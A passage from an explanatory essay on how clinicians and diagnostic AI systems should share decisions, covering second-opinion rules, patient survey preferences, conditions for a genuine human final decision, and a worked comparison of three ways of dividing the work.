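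Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does, because the doctor and the AI may agree for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both be wrong. If every agreement also required a second doctor, AI would save no time. The objection is more serious the more often the doctor and the AI make the same errors. In the example, they are both wrong in 25 of their 700 agreements, or 3.6%, so it makes sense to concentrate on the disagreements. If they shared more errors and were both wrong in 60 cases, they would also agree more often, and 7.8% of their agreements would be wrong.

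A second doctor may also be unavailable or arrive too late. A patient with a clot in the lung, for example, may not be able to wait. In the urgent care study, the AI and the physician differed on some part of the diagnosis or plan in 43% of visits, though a rule limited to diagnosis would require a second doctor less often. A trainee interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* said that a general practitioner asks AI because there is no senior physician to call. Kempt and Nagel accept that their rule assumes that enough doctors are available.

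Doctors could also get around the rule by asking the AI first and then fitting their diagnosis to its answer, as Kempt and Nagel acknowledge in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021). They suggest software that responds only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis.

Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard procedure for resolving disagreements between doctor and machine. They want the doctor to work out what the disagreement is about: the evidence, how much weight it deserves, or what matters to the patient. The doctor can then repeat a test, look for more evidence or change the plan. In their example, the doctor might settle on a short course of blood thinners. This is sensible advice for a hard choice about treatment, but a compromise can be worse than either plan, and some diagnostic questions, such as whether a mole is malignant, have no middle answer.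 The approach also relies on the doctor's discretion, which in many experiments led doctors to reject good advice.

### What patients say they want

Surveys generally find that patients want a doctor in charge. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 US adults in December 2022, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. In a 2021 study by Thomas Ploug and colleagues, Danish adults choosing between hypothetical AI systems cared most about physicians keeping final responsibility, ahead of explanations and tests for discrimination.

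These preferences depend on the task and on what people know. In the same Pew survey, 65% said they would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening. Christopher Robertson and colleagues (2023) had about 2,500 US adults choose between a human doctor and an AI clinic for a diagnosis, and 53% chose the doctor. When the patient's own physician explained that the AI had proved more accurate, the odds of choosing AI rose by 48%.

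All three surveys predate the wide use of LLM assistants in medicine, and people who have since used chatbots for their own health questions may answer differently. Still, Bjelogrlic and colleagues' 2026 workshops in Geneva suggest that the wish for human review persists. A patient who knows that the AI is more accurate and wants a doctor to decide anyway is entitled to that choice, just as patients may refuse a treatment that would help them. But a hospital can't assume that every patient would choose the doctor.

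### What a real final decision requires

The Montreal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for AI, calls for a human to make the final decision in matters that affect a person's life, and for that decision to be "free and informed". A doctor's signature alone does not meet this standard. The doctor needs at least four things:

- Time to consider the case. The raters in the urgent care study spent about 20 minutes on each case, longer than the average visit, which lasted 17.7 minutes.
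- Information about the patient, the grounds for the advice, and how often the system is wrong about similar patients. Advice that appears only when the doctor scrolls down may never reach them.
- Competence to judge the case without the AI, which a doctor may lack outside their own field or lose through long reliance on the software.
- Freedom to refuse the advice, and to follow it when it is unusual, without punishment for a reasonable choice.

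Employers and insurers can take away clinicians' freedom to overrule the machine without changing who formally decides. In 2023, *The Wall Street Journal* described a cancer nurse in California whose hospital's software flagged a patient for sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong, but overriding it required a doctor's approval and she feared discipline if she was mistaken, so she drew the patient's blood. One physician whom Grosser and colleagues interviewed expected health insurers to press doctors to follow AI because it saves money.

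To test whether its doctors really make the decisions, a hospital can record when they overrule the system and later check whether the doctor or the system was right. If doctors almost never overrule a system known to make mistakes, their review is probably a formality. If they overrule it often and are usually wrong, they are free to decide but lack the information or competence to decide well.

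### Three ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Where it fits best | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician decides every case | Choices that depend on the patient's values, or on facts missing from the record | Doctors reject good advice, or approve everything without looking |
| Clinician decides only the exceptions | Frequent, similar decisions with a reliable measure of confidence | Nobody sees the errors the system makes with high confidence |
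| Machine acts alone within fixed limits | A narrow task with a known error rate and a way to refer patients to a doctor | The same flaw affects every patient until someone notices |

Suppose an AI reviews 1,000 cases. It is confident in 800 and gets 780 of them right, and it is unsure in the other 200 and gets 120 right, for a total of 900. If a clinician decides the 200 unsure cases instead and gets 150 right, the total rises to 930. The clinician also has five times as long for each case as they would if they reviewed all 1,000. But if the clinician would get fewer than 120 of the 200 right, the hospital would do better to leave those cases to the AI.

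Twenty errors also pass without a clinician reviewing them, because the machine was confident in those cases. Checking a random 5% of the confident cases would find only one of these errors on average. That is too few to protect individual patients, but over many thousands of cases it is enough to show that the system is getting worse. The clinician would also get less practice with ordinary cases, and so might become worse at judging difficult ones.

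The Swedish breast screening trial comes closest to this arrangement, though a radiologist still read every image. The urgent care software also gave no recommendation when it could not reliably determine whether a patient needed emergency care, but a physician saw every patient.

Letting a machine act alone makes the most sense when the alternative is no care. In a 2024 trial by Risa Wolf and colleagues, 164 young people with diabetes were due for an eye examination. Everyone offered an autonomous AI examination at their diabetes clinic completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. Even if the AI had been somewhat less accurate than the specialist, it would probably have found more disease. Kempt and Nagel likewise exempt places without doctors from their rule.

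That argument doesn't extend to a system meant to diagnose any condition. Microsoft plans to let real patients use MAI-DxO directly at a US medical centre, according to 凤凰网, but a high score on 304 published cases does not establish its error rate for patients who arrive with a cough. Before letting such a system act alone on any task, a hospital could run it on the same patients its doctors see, without showing the doctors its output, and check which patients each gets wrong.
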